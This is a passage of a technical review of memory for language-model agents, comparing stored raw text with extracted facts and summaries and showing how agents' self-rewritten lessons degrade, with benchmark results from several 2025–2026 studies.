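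Both steps are sound, but the limit is weak. For yes-or-no questions, it is never above zero. For a booking reference cut to five characters, it gives a minimum error rate of 13%, but the true minimum is 97%. The limit is also uninformative for most text memories, since even a short summary usually holds more bits than the answer to any single factual question.

Colaco and Lahjouji then claim that a memory written without the question has an effective budget of roughly $B - H(Q)$ for each question, where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the question. They call $H(Q)$ "the precise price of not knowing the query". They don't derive this, and it doesn't follow from their limit. The two steps used to derive the limit apply whether or not the compressor has seen the question, and $H(Q)$ doesn't appear in the result.

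A simple case shows that the claim is wrong in general. Let there be $n$ equally likely questions whose answers are independent and take $b$ bits each. An agent that knows the question needs to keep $b$ bits, and one that doesn't must keep all $nb$ to avoid errors. The price is

$$nb - b = (n-1)\,b, \qquad \text{while} \qquad H(Q) = \log_2 n.$$

The extra memory needed when the question isn't known in advance equals $H(Q)$ for two yes-or-no questions, as in the four-history example, where both are one bit. For the assistant with 1,000 yes-or-no facts, the extra memory is 999 bits but $H(Q)$ is about 10, so the formula is too low. It can also be too high. If all 1,000 questions had the same answer, one bit would answer all of them and no extra memory would be needed, but $H(Q)$ would still be about 10.

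For error-free answers, the price depends on how much the answers differ from one another:

$$\text{price} \approx H(Y_1,\dots,Y_n) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(Y_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is the answer to question $i$. The first term is the information in all the answers together, and the second is the information in an average one. $H(Q)$ measures something else, the length of the message that would tell an archive which answer to fetch. With 1,000 facts in a searchable archive, a ten-bit request spares the agent from carrying the other 999 bits in its context window.

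Colaco and Lahjouji are therefore right that compressing before the question arrives has a drawback, but they greatly understate it for an agent with many unrelated facts. The drawback is small when future questions overlap heavily, for example when they all concern the user's general taste in hotels, but large when any one of many unrelated details might be needed.

### Tests of decision-based memory

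*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* also tests a working system, DeMem, which holds at most $K$ slots of text. DeMem sends each question to one slot, and splits a slot in two when scored answers indicate that two situations can't share it. On LoCoMo, the limit was ten slots, and DeMem used an average of 8.4 by the end of a conversation.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, DeMem scored 92.0% on LoCoMo, compared with 90.6% for Mnemis, a graph-based memory, and 76.3% for the model reading the full history. On LongMemEval, DeMem scored 89.6% and Mnemis 87.2%. The standard deviation between runs was about four percentage points, which is larger than DeMem's lead over Mnemis on either benchmark. In MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks such as shopping and travel planning, DeMem completed 24% of tasks on average, compared with 20% for ordinary retrieval systems.

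A cleaner test of the idea is to change only how existing systems select their evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, DeMem's selection method raised the LoCoMo score of a standard vector-search system from 63.7% to 72.5%, and that of EMem-G, a version of EMem, from 73.7% to 79.9%. The stored text and the amount the model read stayed the same. In a separate check of 1,000 pairs of questions, similarity between the relevant parts of the conversation barely predicted whether the two questions could share evidence. It ranked compatible pairs above incompatible ones 54.8% of the time, where chance is 50%.

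DeMem decides when to split a slot by having language models compare its answers with the benchmark's reference answers, which an agent in ordinary use would lack. Different models mark the final answers, but most of the rival systems get no such feedback. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B model, DeMem scored 49.0%, modestly ahead of two rivals that also learn from task results, which scored 46.6% and 45.0%. When the experimenters reversed 20% of the feedback, DeMem's score with GPT-4o-mini fell from 91.1% to 88.9%, about level with Mnemis at 88.8%. The results support organising memory around decisions when an agent can find out which decisions were good.

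### Human memory as semantic compression

Nagy, Török and Orbán use the same theory to explain human memory errors, in an account they call semantic compression. They propose that people compress experiences using their general knowledge of the world, or semantic memory. This knowledge works as a generative model, which represents the hidden causes behind what a person sees and hears. Memory stores an estimate of those causes, and at recall the person uses the model to fill in everything else. The optimal code minimises

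$$L = D + \beta R,$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger compression. To make predictions, they trained neural networks called β-variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild their input, on chess games, text and sketches.

Chess is a clear test because its patterns are well documented. In a standard experiment, people look at a board for less than ten seconds and then try to rebuild it. Some boards come from real games, and others have the pieces shuffled at random. A player's knowledge is a good code only for positions that fit it, so expertise should help with the real boards but not the shuffled ones. In *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory*, Nagy, Orbán and Wu (2025) report this pattern in studies of chess positions and of invented words.

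The account also explains the word-list errors that fuzzy-trace theory attributes to gist. If the code for a list is roughly "words about sleep", rebuilding the list from it can easily add "sleep" itself. Models trained on text make such errors. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Nagy, Fráter and Orbán explain why details are lost first by assuming that the storage given to each memory shrinks with time. But this account treats gist as the compressed form of the experience, while fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store gist and wording in parallel. A single code doesn't easily explain why Reyna and Kiernan found the two to be independent.

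Nagy, Orbán and Wu identify another problem with the earlier account. A compressor that relies on its model will discard surprising events first, as noise, but people tend to remember them accurately. The researchers give the example of someone learning to make coffee in a stovetop pot. After many good cups, one tastes terrible because the water was too cold at the start. The person had never considered water temperature relevant, so they don't remember it from earlier attempts and can't identify the cause.

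Keeping track of every possible explanation would be impractical, since even four variables can be causally connected in 543 ways, and five in about 29,000. The researchers propose that people work with one explanation at a time and store surprising episodes in nearly raw form in case that explanation turns out to be wrong. In simulations of learning to sort objects into categories, a learner that stored no episodes tended to find too few categories unless the examples arrived in a helpful order. Adding a very small store of raw episodes greatly improved its performance.

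Sun and colleagues also proposed leaving unpredictable experiences in a separate store, but their reason was that learning noise harms generalisation. Nagy, Orbán and Wu's reason is that the learner can't yet tell what is noise. An agent that summarises its own conversations has the same problem, because it judges what is irrelevant by its current understanding of the task.

### What the theory leaves out

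An optimal code is useful only if the agent can find the right part of it. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* estimates three sources of loss for DeMem on a subset of LoCoMo: 0.035 from compression into a limited number of states, 0.047 from choosing the wrong slot, and 0.024 from using a slot's imperfect text to answer. Their sum, 0.106, is an upper limit on the loss, and the observed loss was 0.086. The theory minimises only the compression loss, which is a third of the upper limit.

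The theory also assumes a compressor that follows its code exactly. The encoder $g_q$ can merge two histories, but it never records a refund deadline that nobody mentioned, as a language model can when it writes a summary. Colaco and Lahjouji note that an agent's compressor is a fallible model and that any mistake it makes is stored permanently. The accuracy lost in real extraction and summarising has to be measured.

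Finally, someone has to specify the future questions. The average loss depends on which questions will come and how often, while the worst-case loss depends on which questions are possible. If the traveller's employer later asks the assistant to file her expenses, the assistant will need the exact fare, which had never affected a decision before. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* allows for such changes by periodically clearing what DeMem has learned and starting again. This works in theory because the encoder can still read every history in full, but an assistant that had deleted the fare could not recover it by relearning.

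## Does storing facts or summaries instead of the original text cost accuracy?

Storing facts or summaries instead of the original text usually lowers accuracy. When researchers make this change and leave the rest of the system alone, the system nearly always answers fewer questions correctly. The size of the loss is less certain, ranging from about 4 to nearly 50 percentage points in published comparisons, depending on the questions, the models and the search method.

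### One pipeline with two kinds of store

Comparisons between complete memory systems can't isolate the effect of storage, because the search method, the answering model and often the grading differ too. An therefore built one pipeline and tested it with two stores. One held verbatim chunks, each labelled with its turn and session date. For the other, GPT-4o-mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and wrote short items of eight types, including decisions, events, relationships and personal attributes.

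From there, both versions worked the same way:

1. The system compares the question with the stored items, by meaning and by shared keywords, and takes the best 30.
2. A reranker, a small model that reads the question and one item together, scores the 30 again and keeps 15.
3. GPT-4o answers from those 15 items.
4. GPT-4o-mini marks the answer against the reference answer.

| Benchmark and question type | Questions | Chunks | Extracted items |
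|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: combining facts | 282 | 35.5% | 22.3% |
| LoCoMo: dates and order | 321 | 50.2% | 31.2% |
| LoCoMo: background knowledge | 96 | 47.9% | 34.4% |
| **LoCoMo: total of these three** | 699 | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| LoCoMo: single facts, scored separately | 841 | 82.6% | 49.3% |
| LongMemEval-S: extracting information | 150 | 84.7% | 50.7% |
| LongMemEval-S: several sessions | 121 | 62.8% | 34.7% |
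| LongMemEval-S: changed facts | 72 | 77.8% | 69.4% |
| LongMemEval-S: time | 127 | 50.4% | 36.2% |
| LongMemEval-S: abstention | 30 | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| **LongMemEval-S: total** | 500 | 67.4% | 45.4% |

The differences in the totals are too large to be chance. Of the 699 main LoCoMo questions, the system got 154 right only with chunks and 43 right only with extracted items. The LongMemEval-S differences on changed facts and abstention are small enough to be chance. The versions also differed in a second way, because the extracted items had a graph linking related entries. With the same graph added, the chunks scored 43.1% on LoCoMo, still 15 points above the extracted items.

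Storing the original text was not enough by itself. A simpler system that searched similar chunks by meaning alone scored 27.6% on LoCoMo, no better than extraction. It did about as well as the main chunk system on two of the three question types, but it answered only 14.0% of the questions about dates. An attributes the low score on dates mainly to missing session dates. A message that mentions "yesterday" doesn't identify a day unless the store also records the message's date.

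### What the controls rule out

Extracted items are short, so GPT-4o read about 1,200 tokens when given 15 of them and about 2,100 when given 15 chunks. An experiment tested whether this or another side effect of the swap could explain the gap on the 699 questions.

| Change to the pipeline | Chunks | Extracted items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks no longer overlap | 42.8% | 28.0% |
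| Up to 60 extracted items instead of 15 | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| Search by meaning only | 41.8% | 27.5% |
| One extraction per session | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| New examples in the extraction prompt | 43.9% | 28.5% |
| Claude models extract and answer | 53.9% | 33.2% |

The new examples matter because the original ones resembled LoCoMo conversations and one overlapped with a test question, which could only have helped extraction. A stronger extractor didn't help either. On three of the conversations, items written by GPT-4o scored 30.3% and items written by GPT-4o-mini scored 29.7%. Verbatim turns also scored higher than extracted items in a simple agent that moved old turns into an archive as it went (24.0% versus 13.2%) and on conversations in Chinese, where the gap was widest (82.2% versus 35.6%).

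Size is a more serious complication. A chunk covers several sentences and an extracted item usually covers one fact, so the chunks might win by supplying context rather than exact wording. To separate the two, An stored the original text in sentence-sized pieces and had GPT-4o-mini answer. With about the same amount to read, the exact sentences scored 32.2% and the extracted items 26.5%. More sentences, enough to match the chunks' token count, raised the score to 36.2%. The chunks scored 42.8%. The gap therefore breaks down as

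$$\underbrace{42.8-26.5}_{16.3} \;=\; \underbrace{(32.2-26.5)}_{\text{exact wording: }5.7} \;+\; \underbrace{(36.2-32.2)}_{\text{more to read: }4.0} \;+\; \underbrace{(42.8-36.2)}_{\text{larger pieces: }6.6}.$$

An attributes most of the first two terms to wording, because giving the model more extracted items raised their score by only 1.2 points. That is reasonable, since extra text helps only if it contains something new. But piece size accounts for 40% of the gap, and a developer who stores exact sentences one by one would also lose that part of the accuracy.

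Another test removed tokens at random from every chunk. Accuracy fell from 43.9% with all the tokens to 35.5% with 80% of them, then to 23.9%, 14.6% and 9.0% as the share dropped to 60%, 40% and 20%. The drop shows that the answers depend on the text, but it overstates the loss an extractor would cause, because random deletion damages the grammar as well as removing facts. In a more realistic test, An used a compression model designed to drop the least informative tokens. Keeping 75% of the text lowered accuracy only slightly, from 47.4% to 46.9%, while keeping half lowered it by 10 points.

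### Where the lost answers went

An also looked for the answers themselves. In 147 cases, the system answered correctly from chunks but not from up to 60 extracted items. For 58 of these, all the words of the answer appeared in a single turn of the conversation, so it was possible to search the extracted store for them:

- In 17 cases, no stored item contained the words.
- In 23 cases, they survived only in a field of surrounding text that the system had copied unchanged, and never in a fact that the extractor chose to write.
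- In 18 cases, the extractor had recorded them, but the system failed to find or use them.

Only the 17 are certainly irrecoverable. Because word matching can miss paraphrases, An repeated the test with a model that judged whether any likely item stated the answer in any form. It found an adequate extracted item for only 5 of 115 questions. The model was given at most 20 candidates per question and may have missed some, but paraphrase clearly doesn't account for most of the loss.

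The extractor tended to overlook facts that people implied rather than stated, such as that a speaker was single. It also missed feelings, casual dates like "last Tuesday", and negative preferences, which it sometimes inverted. The traveller's "never flights" is a negative preference.

If the harm comes from discarding text, a store that holds both the original text and the extracted items should avoid it. The combined store scored 42.5% on LoCoMo, compared with 43.9% for chunks alone, and 64.6% on LongMemEval-S, compared with 67.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The extracted facts may still do some harm, because the combined store also scored slightly lower in a later run, and both kinds of item compete for the same 15 places. But the combined store scored far higher than extracted items alone, so most of the loss in accuracy came from replacing the text. Adding extracted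 items to the text didn't improve accuracy.

### Two cases where extracted items did better

An wrote artificial conversations in which each important fact appeared as one clear statement of a type the extractor could recognize, such as a decision or a reminder. Some questions required combining two or three of these facts, for example to explain why someone had made a choice. The pass rate on these questions was 81.0% with the extracted items, 55.5% with ordinary vector search over chunks, and about 25% with the main chunk pipeline. Larger chunks raised the vector search result to 63.0%.

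This is close to the best case for extraction, because every fact fits one item and the questions ask about exactly those facts. The advantage disappeared on the questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S that combine several facts. It may still hold for an agent that handles forms, orders or support tickets, where a developer knows the important fields in advance.

The other case is abstention. LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions each contain a false premise that resembles something in the conversation. The system correctly declined to answer 15.0% of them with extracted items and 6.5% with chunks. A search over chunks finds the similar passage, and GPT-4o answers from it. The extracted items hold less, so a search over them more often returns nothing usable. Both rates are very low, perhaps partly because the prompt specifies "a concise, direct answer" and doesn't mention declining.

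An tried three ways to make the chunk system more likely to decline questions. In one, GPT-4o-mini first checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer. Correct refusals rose from 10.8% to 59.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 44.6% to 25.6%. The other two methods had a similar tradeoff. Combining the stores didn't solve the problem either. In a separate run, the combined store declined 7.0% of the adversarial questions, compared with 4.7% for chunks and 10.3% for extracted items.

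### A second study with smaller losses

Yuan and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they tested every combination of three kinds of store and three kinds of search. GPT-5-mini extracted the facts, wrote the summaries and answered LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions, using five retrieved entries for each question.

| Stored form | Vector search | Keyword search | Both, then reranked |
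|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks of three turns | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

The paper reports that changing the store moved accuracy by 3 to 8 points and changing the search method moved it by 14 to 23, and concludes that search matters more. Its results give different ranges. The best and worst stores are 7.8 points apart with vector search or reranking and 13.3 apart with keyword search. Changing the search method moves accuracy by 10.6 points for summaries and 27.9 for facts.

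The conclusion also depends heavily on keyword search's poor results in this study. Without them, changing the search method changes accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, less than changing the store does. Keyword search isn't always this weak, and in An's pipeline it did as well as vector search. So this study supports the claim that a poor search can reduce accuracy more than a lossy store, but not that storage hardly matters once the search is good.

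Some of the failures that Yuan and colleagues count as retrieval failures may also reflect information lost in storage. With reranking, these failures affected 11.4% of questions when the memory stored raw chunks, 15.1% when it stored facts and 18.2% when it stored summaries. The search method was the same, so the shorter forms either lacked the answer or made it harder to find.

Summaries beat raw chunks only under keyword search, probably because a paragraph about a whole session contains more of the words that a question might use. Summaries scored 63% to 73%, far above the 5.7% that summarising scored in An's LoCoMo test. But Yuan and colleagues stored a separate summary of each session and searched among them, while An's version kept a running summary, updated every 40 turns, plus the last five turns, so very different amounts of information survived in the two studies.

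### Why the two studies disagree

In An's test, chunks of the original text scored 65.1% and extracted items scored 39.7% on the same 1,540 questions, so the question sets don't explain the 25-point gap. Yuan and colleagues found smaller gaps between raw text and extracted facts, from 4 to 10 points depending on the search method.

Their extractor was a newer model. An's test with GPT-4o suggests that a stronger extractor doesn't help much, but the test covered only 185 questions and can't rule out an advantage for a newer extractor. GPT-5-mini may also be better at working out an answer from incomplete facts.

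The size of the gap could also depend on how strictly the answers are marked. An's judge was told to reject partial answers, and a judge that accepted vague ones would shrink the gap. When An had seven models from five companies mark the answers again, the LoCoMo gap stayed between 13 and 17 points, but all seven followed the same strict instructions.

The best clue comes from a simpler pipeline that An built to check the main result. It had a different embedding model, no reranker, and GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. In this pipeline, chunks scored 47.1% and extracted items scored 42.5%. The 4.6-point gap is close to the 5.7-point gap that Yuan and colleagues found with vector search. The change of pipeline raised the score for extracted items by more than 14 points and the score for chunks by about 3.

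An concludes that the reranker widens the gap. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the reranker in an earlier test of the main pipeline lowered the extracted items' score from 28.6% to 20.9%. Something else in the pipeline must lower their score. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the 15.9-point gap measures the accuracy lost with one combination of store and pipeline, not with extraction in general.

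The gap wasn't always small in the simple pipeline, however. In the same pipeline, An also tested the official Mem0 software. With GPT-4o-mini answering the 699 questions, Mem0 scored 36.6% and chunks scored 47.9%, even though Mem0 could return twice as many entries. With GPT-4o for both extraction and answering, on the larger set of 1,540 questions, Mem0 scored 54.7%, chunks 69.9% and the full conversation 74.4%. Mem0 scored 19.3% on questions about dates, compared with 59.2% for chunks, but the two were only two points apart on questions that combine facts.

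### Recall and answer accuracy

Many memory papers report recall, the share of the needed evidence that a search returns, alongside or instead of answer accuracy. The two can differ widely. One paper measured how many of the reference answer's keywords appeared in the retrieved text. Linking the extracted items in a graph raised this score from 25.8% to 71.8%, compared with 61.6% for reranked chunks. But the graph raised answer accuracy by only about 3 points, leaving it far below the accuracy achieved with chunks. Many short items can together contain all the right keywords without any one of them stating the answer.

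*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test in which recall predicted accuracy well. Each question needed one specific fact, and the researchers checked whether the model had received it. An agent that could hold five facts had the right one for 47.3% of questions and answered 36.3% correctly. Across the conditions tested, the model answered correctly 71% to 75% of the time when it had the fact, so accuracy rose and fell with recall. Recall is a good predictor when it measures whether the model has the exact fact a question needs, but it fails when it counts keywords or when an answer depends on how several pieces of information fit together.

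Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, found that one fact-based system located relevant evidence more accurately than a search over the full text. In their example, a full-text search for a question about a career returned many sentences that only mentioned jobs. However, the facts were missing 14.5% more of the reference answers' words than the original dialogue was. Neither result measures answer accuracy, but together they suggest that facts can help a system find the relevant parts of a conversation without being a good replacement for them. The paper's system, TriMem, searches the facts and then retrieves the dialogue they came from.

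### Extraction from longer sessions

The loss can grow with the length of the text that the extractor reads at once. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 60 LongMemEval questions and joined neighbouring sessions in groups of two, four and eight. This lengthened the average session from about 2,300 tokens to 20,000 without changing the dialogue or the questions. They then ran two memory systems, Mem0 and MemU, which both write their entries one session at a time.

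Both systems stored less as the sessions got longer, and their accuracy fell, though not steadily. In one published example, the question was how many days the user had spent camping that year. The correct answer was eight, from a three-day trip to Big Sur and a five-day trip to Yellowstone. Mem0 wrote 162 entries from the original sessions, then 97, 59 and 28 as the sessions got longer. When sessions were joined in fours or eights, it kept only the Big Sur trip. An agent relying on that store would probably answer "three days" with confidence.

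The systems were also unpredictable in which facts they kept. With sessions at their original length, Mem0 recorded that a user had bought a smoker for cooking. It missed the purchase when sessions were joined in pairs, recorded it when they were joined in groups of four, and missed it again in groups of eight. MemU missed it at the two shorter lengths and recorded it at the two longer ones. Whether a fact was recorded depended partly on the surrounding text, so a developer can't assume that an extractor that records a fact in testing will also record it in use.

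This experiment is small and covers two systems. An found no significant difference between extracting 40 turns at a time and one session at a time, but Cai and colleagues count an average of only 586 tokens per LoCoMo session, so the comparison did not include long sessions. Extracting from shorter passages is the obvious remedy, but it takes more model calls and would not recover what the extractor misses even in short sessions.

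### Complete systems that keep the text

*Storage Is Not Memory* (Adler and Zehavi, 2026) argues that agent memory should not be built on extracting information from messages as they are stored. Its system, True Memory, saves each message word for word in a single database file. To answer a question, it combines keyword and vector search, adjusts the ranking for factors such as date and speaker, and applies a reranker. It can also prepare summaries and timelines, but it keeps the original messages.

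On LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, True Memory scored 93.0%, plain vector search over raw text 86.2%, keyword search 80.5% and Mem0 61.4%. GPT-4.1-mini also scored 93.0% when it read the full conversation, so True Memory's search lost almost no accuracy. On LongMemEval, True Memory scored 87.8%, plain vector search 87.0% and Mem0 66.0%. True Memory's elaborate pipeline therefore beat plain vector search by 6.8 points on LoCoMo but by only 0.8 on LongMemEval, where keeping the original text and searching it was nearly as accurate.

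The systems in these comparisons differ not only in what they store but also in how they search, how they rank results and how much text they retrieve. Some rival scores also come from other papers that used different answering models. Adler and Zehavi work for the company that built True Memory, and they warn that their lenient marking produces higher scores than stricter published tests. If penfieldlabs was right that 99 of the 1,540 reference answers are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly should score only about 93.6%, which is less than the 94.5% scored by one rival, EverMemOS.

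EverMemOS is also awkward for the True Memory paper's argument. The paper's introduction lists EverMemOS among the systems that turn conversation into structured records at storage time. Its discussion puts every extraction-based competitor far below True Memory, but only by reclassifying EverMemOS as a retrieval-based design. A fairer reading is that some systems that extract a great deal and search it well can match one that keeps raw text.

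Their evidence that search is the bottleneck has a similar weakness. An early version of True Memory got 357 questions wrong, and the answering model got 330 of them right when it read the whole conversation. But that version kept every message, so its failures had to come from searching or answering. The test is therefore weak evidence about systems that discard text. In ordinary use, True Memory filters out messages that seem unimportant or repetitive, but Adler and Zehavi switched this filter off for all the benchmarks, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

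True Memory's results show that a verbatim store can abstain well. It scored 82.4% on abstention in BEAM-1M, a benchmark of conversations about a million tokens long. The low rates in An's experiment therefore aren't an unavoidable result of keeping raw text, though the benchmarks and models differ. True Memory did worst at putting events in order, scoring 19.5%. A prepared timeline might make that task easier.

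Cai and colleagues also built a verbatim system, Threader, which divides conversations by topic instead of length. With GPT-5-mini answering, Threader scored 90.6% on LongMemEval, compared with 84.8% for EverMemOS and 57.2% for Mem0. When they replaced the topic segments with fixed-size chunks, Threader's score fell to between 80% and 86%, about level with EverMemOS, so much of its lead over EverMemOS came from dividing the text by topic. Mem0 did poorly in all of these tests, but its results may not apply to other systems that extract facts.

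### The case for extraction

Which facts are salient depends on the question, and An's missing answers were often details that nobody would have marked as important at the time. Mem0's developers, as An quotes them, credit its results to "capturing only the most salient facts in memory", on the view that a short list gives the model less to read and less to be distracted by. But in Mem0's own published LoCoMo figures, which An also cites, Mem0 scored 66.9% and a model reading the full conversation scored 72.9%, so here too the facts didn't make up for the missing text.

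The argument is stronger for questions about general preferences. Cai and colleagues tested the 30 such questions in LongMemEval with two answering models. With the small GPT-5-nano, Threader, which stores raw text, scored 63.3%, while two systems that build structured memories, EverMemOS and MemOS, scored 90.0% and 100%. With the stronger GPT-5-mini, Threader rose to 96.7%. A weak model seems to benefit when another model has already worked out what the user likes, while a stronger one can usually work this out from the conversation. On a different benchmark, however, Mem0 still beat Threader at tracking how preferences changed when both used GPT-5-mini, by 66.9% to 63.3%.

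Extraction also makes each question cheaper. In An's test, answering the 699 LoCoMo questions cost $3.84 with chunks and $2.33 with extracted items, including $0.13 for the extraction. But the chunks produced 307 correct answers and the extracted items 196:

$$\frac{\$3.84}{307} \approx \$0.0125, \qquad \frac{\$2.33}{196} \approx \$0.0119.$$

The cost per correct answer was therefore nearly the same. The extra 111 correct answers from chunks cost about 1.4 cents each. This comparison also leaves out the cost of wrong answers, which could, for example, cause someone to miss a refund deadline.

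Whether extraction saves money depends on the answering model and on how often people ask questions. When the cheaper GPT-4o-mini answered, the extracted version cost more in total, $0.27 against $0.23, because the fixed cost of extraction was about half of its total. That fixed cost would be smaller per question for an agent that answers thousands of questions about one conversation. Other extractors are more expensive to run. Cai and colleagues found that storing 100,000 tokens of conversation cost $0.19 with Mem0 and $0.97 with A-Mem, a system that keeps revising linked notes. Threader took 18 seconds and made no language-model calls.

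SeCom keeps segments of the original conversation and removes some of their tokens. An quotes the SeCom paper's claim that this compression "can effectively serve as a denoising mechanism" and so improves retrieval. The results partly support the claim. SeCom keeps 75% of the text by default, and An found almost no loss at that level. But An found no gain in accuracy either, and heavier compression clearly reduced it. SeCom's topic segments scored about 2 points higher than fixed chunks when they kept all their text, so its way of dividing a conversation may help more than its compression.

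EMem's near-verbatim units are the strongest alternative to raw text. They change little beyond replacing pronouns with names, and An reports a published LoCoMo score of 78.0% for the full system. In An's own pipeline, units of this kind scored 36.3% when they took up roughly as much room as the chunks, compared with 47.4% for the chunks and 30.2% for the typed items in the same batch.

An concludes that even light rewriting lowers accuracy. But these units average only about 26 tokens, and in the sentence test, cutting the exact text into small pieces lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. More than half of the 11-point gap could therefore come from size instead of rewriting. An also left out the language model that filters search results in the full EMem system, to keep the pipeline fixed. The experiment shows that near-verbatim units are a poor replacement for chunks in an ordinary pipeline,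 but it doesn't test them with the search designed for them.

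## What happens when an agent keeps rewriting its own memory?

An agent that keeps rewriting its own memory usually improves at first and then gets worse, and it can end up performing worse than it would with no memory. Each rewrite can drop a detail or introduce a mistake, and the next rewrite starts from the result. The fullest evidence comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which found that updating an agent's lessons can do harm even when every example behind them is correct.

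### Puzzles with known answers

Their most controlled tests use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. A generator combines six ways of choosing objects in a grid, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring or mirroring. The model answers by writing a short program. Because the generator sets each puzzle's family and solution, the researchers can tell whether a bad lesson came from bad evidence or from bad writing. They also tested agents on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and everyday apps (AppWorld).

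In some conditions, a model wrote its lessons in one pass over all the trajectories. In others, it processed the same trajectories in batches, updating its lessons after each one, as a working agent would. At test time the solver read every lesson in the store, so wrong answers could not result from a failed search.

### An early gain and a long decline

On ScienceWorld, the agent's score peaked near the 20th memory update and then fell through the 100th, sometimes to below its score without memory. On WebShop, a method called Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 with lessons from eight examples and 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as an agent with no memory.

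A good starting memory did not prevent the decline. In a test on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful trajectories. GPT-5-nano then rewrote the whole memory 200 times, reading six more examples each time. Qwen3.5 models of three sizes used the memory on 48 chores.

| Model using the memory | Solved without memory | Best result | Solved after 200 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35, after 20 rewrites | 15 |
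| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 35, after 20 rewrites | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 41, before any rewrite | 22 |

GPT-5-nano is much weaker than GPT-5.4, so part of this decline may come from the weaker model degrading the stronger one's notes. The puzzle tests avoid that problem because GPT-5.4 both wrote the lessons and used them.

### Failing puzzles it had already solved

Zhang and colleagues picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They showed it the puzzles again one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved at least 18. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its results give about 54% as the accuracy.)

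The gap was smaller across ten repeats of the experiment. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in a single pass and 55.8% with lessons updated puzzle by puzzle.

The perfect starting score was probably partly luck. The researchers ran a larger test on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least five of ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
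|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one pass | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

If all 33 puzzles had a success rate of at least 50%, an average of 58.5% means GPT-5.4 solved at most five of them every time, so it can't have been reliable on all of the original 19. The drop from 58.5% to 38.5% is a better estimate of the harm than the drop from 100% to 52.6%.

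The strongest evidence is in the last column, which shows that 11 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs after one pass. A puzzle with a 50% chance of success in each run has only about a one in a thousand chance ($0.5^{10}$) of going unsolved in all ten. The average had hardly changed, so accuracy on the other 22 puzzles must have risen to about $55.1 \times 33/22 \approx 83\%$. The lessons had made some puzzles much easier and others nearly impossible.

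### Separating the causes

An update can damage an agent's memory in several ways. The model may lose information when it first turns an example into a lesson, its old lessons may bias how it reads a new example, or it may spoil an old lesson while editing it. To separate these causes, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 solved puzzles, one at a time and in the same order, and varied only what it could see and do during an update. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

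| What the model could do at each update | Could it see its old lessons? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | Yes | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | Yes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | Yes | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only | No | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw puzzles and solutions | Not applicable | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons in place and seeing old lessons were about equally harmful, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step. It cites the 6.8-point gain between the first two rows, but the add-only version in the second row also lost the ability to delete lessons, which helped by 14 points. The first and third rows differ only in rewriting, which lowered the score by 20.8 points. The second and fourth differ only in whether the agent saw old lessons, which lowered the score by 20.0 points. The paper reports no repeat runs for the three restricted versions,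 and repeats of the ordinary version had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so only the larger differences are informative.

Old lessons did less harm when updates were larger. With eight puzzles per update, the model did slightly better when it could see its old lessons, perhaps because they showed where new material belonged. Hiding them is also impractical, because the model then can't tell what it has already written. With the lessons hidden at this update size, it produced nearly five times as many entries and eventually overran its context window. Larger updates are more practical. Accuracy was 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update and rewriting allowed.

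Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, between 70.0% with add-only lessons and 76.6% with raw solutions, to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. But those raw solutions were program code. When the raw examples explained their solutions in words, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with add-only lessons. The model may therefore have lost little besides the exact code when it first wrote the lessons.

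In another version, the agent could keep raw examples, delete them or turn them into lessons, and it mostly kept them. The raw examples alone worked about as well as both kinds of memory together, while the lessons alone worked no better than no memory. In the ten-run repeats, agents with this choice finished between 8 points behind and 6 points ahead of agents that had to write lessons every time, depending on the size of the updates. Those results don't support the abstract's claim that the choice doubled accuracy.

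### Three kinds of bad lesson

Misgrouping happens when the model draws one lesson from examples that need different rules. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which came from all six families, the memory held a single lesson. It began "Extract connected objects, choose the largest as a frame" and continued with instructions to erase everything outside the frame and hollow out whatever was inside. One test puzzle only required erasing every object of a certain colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that passed on all ten test grids, but with the lesson it mistook an object of that colour for a frame, and its program failed on all ten.

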